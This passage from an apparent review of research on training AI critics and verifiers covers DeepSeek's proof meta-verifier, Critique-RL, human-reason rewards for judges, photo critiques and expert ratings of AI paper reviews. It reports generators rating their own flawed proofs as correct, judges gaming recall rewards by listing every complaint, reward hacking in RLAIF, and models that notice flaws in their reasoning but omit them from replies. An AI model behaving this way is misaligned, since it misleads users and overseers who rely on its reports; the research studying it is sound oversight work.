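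After DeepSeek added the meta-verifier to the training, the average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier assigned these grades, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so the increase doesn't show how many more of the critiques an expert would accept. The steady accuracy of the predicted scores is somewhat reassuring, because the easiest way to earn a higher grade is to report fewer flaws, and a verifier that did this indiscriminately would score flawed proofs too highly.

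### Is it easier to judge a critique than to write one?

DeepSeek's method assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea by giving multiple-choice exam questions to 32 people with bachelor's degrees. On the school mathematics questions, their accuracy was 66.3% when they answered from scratch, 82.5% after they compared two other people's answers, and 90.6% after they also compared two critiques of those answers.

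Wen and colleagues conclude that critiquing a critique can be easier than critiquing an answer. But participants who judged critiques had more of other people's work to draw on. To compare the two methods at about the same total effort, the researchers combined several critiques of each answer by majority vote. The majority vote scored 86.6% on mathematics, 4 points below the people who judged critiques. On the other four exams, the gap was between 0 and 2.6 points. Each exam had 64 questions, so these gaps amount to three questions at most.

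Results were less consistent when an AI model wrote the answers and critiques. On an English exam, people who read answers from Qwen2.5-72B scored 67.2%, while those who also read its critiques scored 64.1%. The study therefore only weakly supports DeepSeek's assumption. It also tested a different skill, choosing between two arguments about an exam question, which may be much harder than confirming that a particular step of a proof is wrong.

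### Rewarding a generator for admitting its mistakes

DeepSeek next used the verifier's scores to train a generator. When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded it for both the proof, *Y*, and its assessment of the proof, *Z*:

*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × (0.76 × *R*<sub>Y</sub> + 0.24 × *R*<sub>Z</sub>)

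*R*<sub>Z</sub> = *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>

*R*<sub>Y</sub> is the verifier's score for the proof. *R*<sub>score</sub> now measures how close the generator's score for its own proof is to the verifier's. *R*<sub>meta</sub> is the grade for the flaws the generator reports in its proof.

A generator that writes a fatally flawed proof receives a reward of 0 if it rates the proof as perfect, and 0.24 if it scores the proof 0 and identifies a real flaw. For a proof with a minor error, the reward is 0.50 if the generator rates the proof as perfect and 0.62 if its assessment is accurate. For a correct proof that the generator recognizes as correct, the reward is 1. The generator therefore gets a higher reward for identifying a flaw than for rating the flawed proof as perfect, and an even higher reward for fixing it.

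The weakness is that every term depends on the verifier's judgement. If the verifier accepts a flawed proof, the generator earns full reward for both the proof and its claim that the proof is correct.

### Labelling harder proofs automatically

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the verifier needs new examples to learn from. Expert labels take longer to produce as the proofs get harder, so DeepSeek automated the process:

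1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a flaw several times. The critique counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. The procedure looks at the critiques that gave the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, the proof gets that score. If no critique reports a valid flaw, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

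For example, suppose five of eight critiques give a proof 1, three give it 0, and the procedure requires two valid critiques. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the three objections, the proof gets 0 even though most critiques approved it. This makes sense because a flaw can be real even if most critiques miss it.

This procedure completely replaced expert labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but they give no figures.

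The procedure can't detect a flaw in a proof if the verifier misses it every time. It labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns to accept similar ones. Kong and colleagues' experiment with eight readings of each proof suggests this could happen often, because the readings shared many mistakes. DeepSeek also starts each round's generator from a copy of the verifier, so the two probably miss some of the same flaws. Regular expert checks of proofs the procedure has labelled correct would show how serious the problem is.

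### Competition results

DeepSeek's final model both writes and verifies proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts by writing 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. For each of the 64 best-scoring proofs, it then takes eight critiques and writes a revised proof from each one. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if it judges a proof correct in all 64 critiques. Mathematicians then graded the best proof of each problem.

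The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. Both scores were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

These results are better evidence of the critic's ability than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, because experts graded the proofs and the model had only its own critiques to guide its revisions. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified real flaws in its own proof, but there were only four such problems across the three competitions. It's unclear how much the meta-verifier contributed, since DeepSeek didn't enter a version trained without it.

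The comparison with other companies' models is less convincing. On 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, its model's proofs scored higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject. But DeepSeek's verifier assigned the scores, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to get high scores from it.

### Critique-RL and the reward for a successful repair

A critic can also be rewarded when the generator corrects its answer after reading the critique. The correction means the critique was probably useful, so nobody has to judge its reasoning. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train small critics, but not the generator, on mathematics problems with known answers. The generator answers a question, the critic judges the answer and suggests changes, and the generator tries again.

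Rewarding the critic only for whether the generator's second answer was right made the critic too cautious. It stopped the generator from spoiling correct answers but didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This critic corrected more mistakes but also led the generator to abandon more correct answers. Neither reward taught the critic to recognize both right and wrong answers, since neither depended directly on the critic's verdict.

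Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. In the second, it maximizes:

*r*<sub>refine</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>dis</sub> − *β*<sub>2</sub> × KL

The first term is 1 if the generator's second answer is right. The second is the verdict reward from stage one, which is kept to preserve the critic's ability to judge. KL measures how much the critic has changed since the end of stage one. The paper gives *β*<sub>1</sub> as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, so the intended balance between verdicts and repairs is unclear.

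With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, stage one raised verdict accuracy from 66.5% to 78.7%. The generator's accuracy after reading the critiques rose much less, from 44.2% to 45.9%, which shows that a critic can become much better at spotting wrong answers without giving much more useful advice about them. Stage two raised the generator's accuracy to 48.6%.

The next table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only repairs.

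| Critic | Accuracy of the final answers | Accuracy of the critic's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | – |
| Trained to imitate example critiques | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| CTRL | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Critique-RL | 70.6% | 84.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 9.02 points is Critique-RL's improvement over using no critic. Critique-RL beats CTRL, the best alternative by this average, by 3.9 points. Its lead in verdict accuracy is larger, at about 9 points, as one would expect from a method that rewards verdicts directly.

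Xi and colleagues also report that 93.3% of 600 sampled critiques were of high quality. However, they sampled only from cases in which the generator had corrected a wrong answer. This excluded critiques that failed to help or that led the generator to spoil a correct answer, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the critic is right. The rater was also a model, GPT-4o, although it had the correct answers and solutions to refer to.

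The same sample shows why a repair is an imperfect test of a critique. All 600 original answers were wrong, but only 96.2% of the critiques gave the right verdict. In the other 23 or so cases, the critic misjudged the answer and the generator corrected it anyway. Rewarding repairs would have reinforced those critiques too.

### Rewarding the location of an error

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who used the proof assistant Lean to label steps, reward a verifier mainly for locating errors:

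*r* = 0.7 × *R*<sub>step</sub> + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

For a flawed proof, *R*<sub>step</sub> is the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it flags. Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are incorrect and the verifier flags only step 6. Then *R*<sub>step</sub> is 1 × 0.5, and the total reward is 0.65. A verifier that flagged every step or accepted every step would get an *R*<sub>step</sub> of 0. Scoring the steps makes it harder to get a high reward by guessing the verdict, but the verifier can still flag the right step for the wrong reason.

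The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on these labels and an identical one on PRM800K, the older collection of human step labels. When judging Pandit and colleagues' olympiad solutions, the first model reached a balanced accuracy of 72.8% and the second reached 63.1%. The practical benefit was much smaller. When the Lean-trained verifier chose one proof from 16 attempts at an olympiad-level problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

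They also trained a copy of the model to solve problems instead of checking proofs. Its accuracy on the problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but the copy became no better at labelling proof steps and slightly worse on four other verification tests. At least for a model of this size, learning to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it a better critic.

A critic can also be rewarded for persuading a judge, which forces it to give reasons. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic learned to classify answers as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for its own verdicts, but it learned slowly when it had to convince another model of the correct verdict. The judge's decisions may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the critic's arguments may have changed the judge's verdict too rarely.

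### From checkable work to other fields

All of these methods work best where somebody can check the answer. They would be much more valuable if training a critic on proofs or code also made it better at critiquing an essay or a business plan. The most encouraging evidence of this is still OpenAI's CriticGPT, which was trained only on code but found problems in answers on other subjects.

Critique-RL's results on unfamiliar tasks are mixed. Adding the 7-billion-parameter critic raised the generator's accuracy by 9.4 points on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, but by only 2 points on TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. Both sets have answer keys, so neither tests the critic on work that can't be checked.

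In another test on TheoremQA, with a stronger generator, Critique-RL's critic judged answers correctly 51.1% of the time, more than double the rate for critics trained by other methods. Xi and colleagues take this as a sign of strong generalization. But only 21.6% of the generator's first answers were right, so a critic that rejected every answer would have scored 78.4%. The other critics scored between 21% and 25%, about what they would have scored by approving every answer. Critique-RL's critic approved fewer wrong answers, but this made little difference to the generator's final accuracy, which was 30.4% with Critique-RL's critiques and 29.8% with those of a critic trained only to imitate examples.

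*CritICL* (2026) tested whether critiques of small models' mistakes help a model solve new problems when included in its prompt. On mathematics, the model averaged 59.7% with critiques of mathematical mistakes and 58.4% with critiques of answers to science questions. Some mistakes, such as ignoring a condition in the question, occur in both subjects, while others, such as misusing a particular formula, don't. The experiment didn't train a critic, so it shows only that the content of critiques can be useful on problems other than the ones they were written about.

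Other researchers train a critic in the field where they want to use it, rather than relying on transfer from another field. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) did this for machine-learning research proposals, using experimental results to determine the correct verdicts. Its trained 35-billion-parameter model judged 68.5% of the proposals correctly, compared with 54.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model without this training. Most of the improvement came from imitating about 11,000 critiques written by Gemini, which raised the smaller model's accuracy from 49.9% to 65.4%. Rewarding the model for correct verdicts produced the rest.

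Xi and colleagues also trained a critic for news summaries, which have no answer key. A reward model scored each summary before and after revision, and the critic learned to predict the first score and raise the second. Its average error in predicting the score fell from 2.77 to 0.98, and the summaries improved slightly. Because this critic trained on summaries from the start, the result doesn't show whether skill in mathematics carries over. The same reward model also judged the results, and a critic that learns to predict its scores also learns its biases.

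In creative writing, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) also trains critics directly on the task, using 6,000 writing prompts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains a model to write better stories, using the model's comparisons of its own stories as the reward. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Models' judgements of fiction can evidently be used to improve a generator, but this doesn't show that a critic could explain what is wrong with a story.

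### What people still have to provide

All of these methods still need human work. DeepSeek needed mathematicians to score proofs and critiques at the start, and its automatic procedure can still send them the cases it can't settle. Those probably include some of the hardest proofs, which take the longest to grade. If the generator's proofs become too difficult for the available experts, nobody will be able to check whether the automatic labels are still right.

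Kong and colleagues used about 2,000 expert annotations. The experts spent most of their time on proofs that were difficult to judge, many of which were invalid. When these annotations were added to the training data, the verifier became too strict, accepting only 56.8% of valid proofs, down from 66.1%. The researchers corrected this by having models repair flawed proofs according to the experts' suggestions, which produced about 1,200 more valid examples. The verifier then accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones. On the same 94 test proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of valid proofs and rejected 80.0% of invalid ones. A few thousand well-chosen examples can therefore make a fairly small model a better verifier than a much stronger one, at least on the kind of proof it was trained on.

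Critique-RL doesn't need expert critiques, but it does need problems with known answers. School mathematics has plenty of these, but open research questions have no known answers. The method of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues needs theorem statements written in Lean, and 98% of their proofs came from two public collections. Models could write new statements, but the method would still work only for arguments that Lean can express. *SWE-Critix* depends on software tests, which can't reveal a bug that nobody wrote a test for. The critic of research proposals depends on experiments that somebody has to run.

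Labels for a short story or a piece of advice have to come from people's opinions or from a model that imitates them, because no proof assistant or test can supply them. A critic trained on those labels can learn the raters' mistakes along with their good judgement.

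## Critiques of everyday answers and creative work

Most requests to chatbots have no answer key. For example, no test can establish which of two explanations of the French Revolution is better, or whether a photograph needs a tighter crop. Researchers therefore compare a model's critique with the reasons people gave for their own opinions of the same work. A critique that doesn't match those reasons can still be correct.

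### Chat answers and the reasons people give

HelpSteer3 is the main collection of such reasons. To build it, people compared two chatbot answers to the same request, chose the better one and wrote why. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* to test judge models, which read both answers, write a critique and pick one.

In one example, the first answer lists several causes of the French Revolution and the second mainly blames Louis XVI's weak leadership. The human annotator prefers the first because the second is historically inaccurate. A judge model makes the same choice, but its critique describes both answers as factually correct and praises the first for its structure.

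To measure how often this happens, the researchers had another model compare each critique with the human one:

1. It picks out the key arguments in both, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. If the person identified a fatal error, only that error counts on the human side.
2. It counts the matches. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same answer.
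3. It computes F1, and the critique counts as sound if this is above 0.5.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better answer, its critique failed this test 26.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a small model trained specifically as a judge. All three models are now old. On competition mathematics, however, models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, because a judge that guesses between two options is right half the time.

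The test penalizes a critique for making good points that the person didn't make. Suppose a person names one fatal error, and a model names the same error and adds two other strong arguments. Recall is 1 and precision is 1/3, so F1 is exactly 0.5 and the critique fails. The 26.1% may therefore include critiques that identified the same problem as the person.

Still, the human critiques make the scoring considerably more reliable. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 45 of the labels when it used this method, but with only 36 without the human critiques.

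### Rewarding judges for human reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained judges on these comparisons. A judge received a reward of 0 for picking the wrong answer, 1 for picking the right one, and a bonus if its critique also passed the F1 test. Few comparison datasets include written reasons, so they trained a second model to predict the bonus for pairs that had only a verdict.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, published in October, replaced the single pass-or-fail bonus with a list of points. One model, trained on human critiques, writes one to five points that a good critique of the two answers should make. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, where "incorrect" means that the critique contradicts it. The score is:

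score = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

Here *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique that matches two of four points and omits the other two scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it contradicts one of the other two instead of omitting it, the score falls to 4/7, or 0.57. The list also helps when a judge picks the wrong answer in all eight attempts, because the judge can use it to revise one of them.

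The formula doesn't depend on the critique's other claims, so a judge could add an invented complaint about something that isn't on the list without lowering its score. DeepSeek's method for mathematics does penalize invented flaws.

The table shows how often judges picked the answer that people preferred in HelpSteer3, before and after training.

| Judge | Before training | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
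|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 60.0% | 71.3% | 73.8% |
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion | 72.1% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Li and colleagues, 12 billion | 71.3% | 75.8% | 77.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the verdicts, and the reasons added two or three points. This gain is small, but both papers also found a gain from the reasons on other tests. Wang and colleagues overstate theirs. They report an average of 64.8% for their 7-billion-parameter judge across seven tests, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%. The corrected average reduces the benefit of rewarding reasons from 3.2 points to 1.9.

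The critiques themselves improved more clearly. When the 12-billion-parameter judge in *EnGRICH* picked the right answer, its critique failed the key-argument test 17.1% of the time, compared with 25.8% for a version trained without the reward for reasons. This result doesn't show that the judge gives better reasons than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because GPT-5.5 did the scoring this time and the prompts were different.

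Li and colleagues also used a more detailed test of how closely a judge's critique matched a person's feedback. GPT-5.5 turned each person's feedback into a checklist of three to seven points, split the judge's critique into separate claims, and matched the two lists one to one, with partial credit for partial matches. The score, F1, is twice the total credit divided by the combined number of points and claims. The 12-billion-parameter judge scored 19.4 out of 100 with the reward for reasons and 15.0 without it.

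If a person makes four points and a model makes eight claims, an F1 of 19 means roughly one match. A judge can therefore fail the key-argument test only 17% of the time and still miss most of what people said, because that test covers decisive reasons while the checklist score counts every point. The checklist score also falls whenever a critique makes a claim that the person didn't, even if the claim is true. A model that covered all four points in twelve claims would score only 50.

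Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were useful by having Gemini 2.5 Pro revise pairs of answers, following critiques from judges trained with and without the reward for reasons. On 164 programming problems, critiques from the judge trained with the reward led to a correct program 87.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the other judge, a difference of eight problems. On mathematics the difference was 1.4 points. The gains are modest, but they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the reasons.

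### Critiques of photographs

The criticized work in HelpSteer3 comes from chatbots. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) instead studied critiques of photographs that people had taken and posted on r/photocritique, a Reddit forum for feedback. They collected 1,227 posts, each with the three highest-ranked critiques from other users. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, then wrote three critiques of each photograph.

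The human critiques averaged 54 words. The models' averages ranged from 101 to 151, although the prompt allowed them to write as few as 50.

The researchers compared the critiques using four automatic measures of similarity. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and SBERT compares their general topic. BERTScore compares individual words in context, and BLEURT is a model trained to rate whether two texts mean the same thing. The researchers scored each model critique against whichever of the three human critiques it most resembled, and for comparison scored each human critique against the other two.

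| Measure | Human critiques compared with each other | GPT-5.5 | Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B, told to write 20–45 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.147 | 0.143 | 0.147 | 0.163 |
| SBERT | 0.514 | 0.649 | 0.648 | 0.618 |
| BERTScore | 0.114 | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.175 |
| BLEURT | −1.077 | −0.880 | −0.876 | −0.833 |

On SBERT and BLEURT, the models' critiques of photographs were more similar to the human critiques than the human critiques were to each other. Ghiasvand and colleagues call this a measurement artefact, not evidence that models critique photographs as well as people do.

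The first is length. When they told the same Gemma model to write 20 to 45 words about the same photographs, it overtook the human scores on ROUGE-L and BERTScore as well.

The second comes from two control experiments on 500 of the posts. The models received the right title and description with either the wrong photograph or none. GPT-5.5 had an SBERT score of 0.651 with the right photograph, 0.541 with the wrong one and 0.579 with none. All three are higher than the human score of 0.514, so a model can outscore humans on this measure without seeing the photograph. Much of the similarity evidently comes from the photographer's description and the usual vocabulary of photo critique.

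Better models depended more on the image. Giving the models the right photograph instead of none raised GPT-5.5's SBERT score by 0.07 and Kimi-K2.6's by 0.09, compared with an average gain of about 0.03 across the experiments.

Two people compared 150 pairs of critiques, each with one by a model and one by a person, and rated how similar the two were in substance on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.59, between "mostly different" and "half similar". But the raters didn't compare pairs of human critiques, which might have seemed just as different.

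People were more selective than the models. They mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques, lighting in 23% and mood in 11%, while GPT-5.5 mentioned them in 99%, 78% and 64%. The real gaps are probably smaller, because the researchers detected topics by searching for keywords, which missed more in the human critiques. People may also have been selective partly because they were writing in a forum, where they could skip points that others had already made. But the models still covered more topics than people when the models had to write 30 to 60 words, and they tended to repeat themselves across their three critiques of a photograph.

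None of this shows that the models' critiques are worse. Four models judged which critique in a pair would be more useful to the photographer, and on average they preferred GPT-5.5's to the human one 94% of the time. With a limit of 30 to 60 words, they still preferred it 86% of the time. GPT-5.5 was one of the four judges, but even Claude Opus 5, the least favourable judge, preferred GPT-5.5's critiques 85% of the time without the limit and 75% with it. For weaker models, the result depended almost entirely on the judge. GPT-4o preferred InternVL3-8B's critiques 81% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 preferred them only 9% of the time.

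The photographers are the obvious people to ask. A beginner might well prefer a critique that covers everything from lighting to mood, while an experienced photographer might want the one remark that explains why the picture doesn't work.

### Critiques that nobody requested

All these models were told to write a critique. In everyday use, people often don't notice a problem, so the model has to raise it unprompted. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 3,146 flawed requests, most with images. The flaws were in the users' questions or images, not in other models' answers, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well models critique each other.

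In one case, the question asked for the name of a structure at the base of the skull, but the image was a geometry diagram. GPT-5.2 confidently named a structure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the mismatch and asked for clarification.

On average, the 14 models pointed out the flaw in 33.2% of cases and made no criticism in about two-thirds. The best, Qwen3-VL-235B, pointed it out 60.0% of the time. All of these models have since been superseded. The test counts a model as missing the flaw if it corrects the flaw without mentioning it, though some users might be happy with that.

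Five of the models had reasoning that the researchers could read. In that reasoning, the models noticed the flaw 47% of the time, but they mentioned it in their replies only 28% of the time. On average, they left out 46% of the flaws they had noticed, ranging from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for ByteDance's Doubao. OpenAI worried in 2022 that its models knew about problems they didn't articulate, and these results are more direct evidence of this behavior because the criticism appears in the reasoning. For these models, a good part of the problem is unwillingness to object rather than inability to find the flaw.

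Training models to object more would also make them object to more sound requests. Qwen3-VL-235B reported a flaw in 18.8% of 639 sound requests, compared with 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If one request in ten were flawed, and each model caught flaws at the same rate as it did on the matching flawed requests, about 26% of Qwen's objections would be justified, compared with 74% of Claude's.

### When a different reason is a wrong one

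*MMPCBench* uses planted flaws, so it can show what a model missed. For a chat answer or a photograph, a model's reasons can only be compared with other people's, and they can differ in several ways.

Sometimes the two contradict each other. In the French Revolution example, the person rated the second answer inaccurate and the model rated it correct, a disagreement a historian could settle. But the model's other reason, that the first answer is better structured, is compatible with everything the person wrote. During training, *EnGRICH* marks a contradiction as incorrect and an omission as missing, but it still gives no credit for a different valid reason.

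If the person complained about something that the model never mentioned, the model has probably missed something, because in everyday work the user's complaint is often what matters most. A point that only the model raised isn't evidence of a mistake, since people rarely write down everything they notice. Recall is therefore more informative than F1 here. In Wang and colleagues' check of 49 critiques, recall over all the human criticisms agreed with the hand labels on 46, and F1 over the key arguments agreed on 45. But they found that judges tend to exploit recall when it's used as a reward. The easiest way to raise recall is to list every possible complaint, and the photo critiques suggest that models already tend to do this.

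A second person's judgments would help to interpret the mismatches. If two people who prefer the same answer give different key reasons 5% of the time, a model's rate of 26% points to a weakness. If they differ 25% of the time, the model agrees with a person about as often as another person does.

The most direct solution is to have people rate the unmatched points without knowing who wrote them, judging separately whether each is true and whether it matters. In Kim and colleagues' study of research papers, most such points were correct. Everyday answers and photographs may be different, since a remark about mood or formatting can easily be true but unimportant.

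## Reviews of scientific papers, rated point by point by scientists

In 2026, Kim and colleagues had experts rate every criticism in reviews of 82 scientific papers, including criticisms that only a model raised. Rating this thoroughly is expensive, and it made the study's comparison of models with expert human critics unusually careful. People wrote the papers, so the study doesn't test how well models critique each other.

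Earlier studies of AI reviewers mostly compared verdicts, such as whether a model and a human reviewer both recommended a paper. Human verdicts are a poor standard because committees often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some earlier studies did examine the comments themselves. Liang, McFarland, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's feedback with that of human reviewers on 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and on conference papers.

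### How the scientists rated the reviews

Kim and colleagues chose papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Each paper's peer reviews and pre-review manuscript were public, so the models could read the same version as the reviewers. The researchers split the first-round reviews, from up to three reviewers per paper, into single criticisms.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro then each reviewed the papers. They worked as agents that could open the supplementary files, read and run the authors' code, and search the web, except for the publisher's sites.

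Scientists from the paper's own subfield answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is it correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, how significant is it? A score of 2 means that addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 means that it matters a little, and 0 means that the review would be better without it.
3. If it scored at least 1, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

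A criticism counts as "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has enough evidence. A remark about a typo, for example, can be correct and have enough evidence, but it isn't fully positive because it hardly matters.

The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table gives averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
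|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the top-rated human (*p* = 0.009), though the size of its lead is uncertain (95% confidence interval 3 to 20 percentage points). The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human, and all three models scored well above the lowest-rated human.

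All three models were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but GPT-5.2 more than made up for this because its correct criticisms were more significant. About 70% of them also passed the other two tests, compared with about 52% of the top-rated human's.

Its lead therefore depends mainly on the ratings of significance, which the scientists agreed on least. Two scientists rating the same criticism gave it the same significance score only 60% of the time. Random disagreement wouldn't favour either the models or the human reviewers, but a shared bias could. The scientists evidently knew which reviews came from models, because a survey asked them to compare the AI and human reviewers. The models also had to give each criticism a headline claim and supporting quotations, which may make it seem more significant than the same point made in a sentence to an editor.

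The choice of papers may have helped the models too. All 82 were eventually published, some as early as 2020, and their reviews are public. Blocking the publishers' sites stopped the models from looking these up, but the models could have seen some in training.

### What the five-criticism limit does

The human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, while the AI reviews, which were limited to five, averaged 4.2. Kim and colleagues say the limit holds the models to a stricter standard, which is true if the aim is to cover everything wrong with a paper. But the limit also makes it easier to achieve a high *share* of good criticisms, because it gives the models, unlike the human reviewers, a reason to leave out minor ones.

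Counting ratings instead of averaging percentages gives rather different results. The counts below include some criticisms twice, because 27 of the papers had two raters.

| Reviewer | Ratings | Fully positive | Not fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 1,139 | 544 | 595 |
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 259 | 183 |
| Lowest-rated human | 833 | 244 | 589 |

The top-rated human reviewer made about twice as many fully positive criticisms as GPT-5.2 and three times as many lesser ones. GPT-5.2 made about as many fully positive criticisms as the lowest-rated human, but less than a third as many lesser ones. An author with little time might prefer GPT-5.2's review, while one who wants to fix as much as possible before publication would do better with the top-rated human's.

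When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the top-rated human's in only 48.6% of cases, even though GPT-5.2 had the higher share of good criticisms. The other two models matched or beat the top-rated human in less than a third of cases.

The fairest test would ask human reviewers for only their five most important points, or let the models write as much as people do. Kim and colleagues came close to the second option when they ran GPT-5.4 with a limit of fifteen criticisms per paper and it averaged 7.4, but a model rated those criticisms rather than scientists.

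### Which points people and models have in common

Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms to find out how often reviewers make the same point. Two criticisms match if they have the same target and say the same thing about it. A complaint that a figure lacks error bars, for example, doesn't match a complaint about the same figure's colours. Because there were 65,704 pairs, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide which ones matched. It agreed with human labels on 92.7% of a test sample, and they corrected their estimates for its errors.

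Only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another human's review of the same paper. A single AI review contained a similar share of a human reviewer's criticisms, about 27%.

Models and people tended to look at the same parts of a paper. Of the targets that a human reviewer had criticized, such as sections and figures, the three AI reviews together addressed 83%, but they made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

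About 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. These were correct nearly as often as the models' other criticisms, but they scored 2 for significance less often. Of these unmatched criticisms, 48.1% were fully positive, which is almost exactly the top-rated human's overall rate, so the points that only a model raised were about as good as a strong reviewer's average point.

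In the paper, about 21% of the pairs made by taking one criticism from each of two AI reviews matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviews. This gap is exaggerated because the AI reviews are shorter, and shorter reviews can reach a higher match rate. If two reviewers each make four criticisms and agree on all of them, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%. With nine criticisms each, full agreement gives only 9 matches out of 81, or 11%. Relative to the highest rates possible for reviews of these lengths, the AI reviewers overlap about three times as much as people do, rather than six or seven times.

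The three models' reviews overlap only partly, though. One AI review covers 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and three together cover 46%. Three would still cover 27% if they all made the same points, and about 61% if each found points independently of the others. A second or third model therefore adds something, but less than its separate review might suggest. Kim and colleagues conclude that replacing one human reviewer with a model would hardly reduce the variety of opinion on a panel, while replacing all of them would reduce it a lot.

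### Three common mistakes and a strength

The scientists could also comment on the reviews in their own words. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about the models' weaknesses into 16 categories, and just over half of the comments fell into the three largest.

The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that a model didn't know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 reviewed a paper from the LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and objected that the authors hadn't published the settings and fitted values an outsider would need to reproduce their result. The scientist who rated this agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN keeps such information internally and doesn't expect authors to share it.

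Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. As a hypothetical example, a reviewer might tell authors who studied patients at one hospital to repeat the work in five countries, although the paper makes no claims about other hospitals. More data would be better, so the criticism is hard to call false, but the authors can't reasonably act on it.

In 37 comments, scientists said that a model had reported something as missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper projecting air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known tendency of climate models to underestimate fine-particle pollution there. The paper has an equation for this correction and several lines explaining it. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the limited amount of text that a model can handle at once. When a paper and its supplementary files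 exceed the limit, the agent summarizes what it has read and loses details.

Only the last of these is a plain factual error. A criticism of the first two kinds can be rated correct and still waste an author's time, so the models' correctness rates understate the problem. The models scored well on significance even though their best-known fault is exaggerating minor issues. These findings are compatible because the comments describe what stood out to the scientists, not how often it happened across their nearly 1,400 ratings of AI criticisms.

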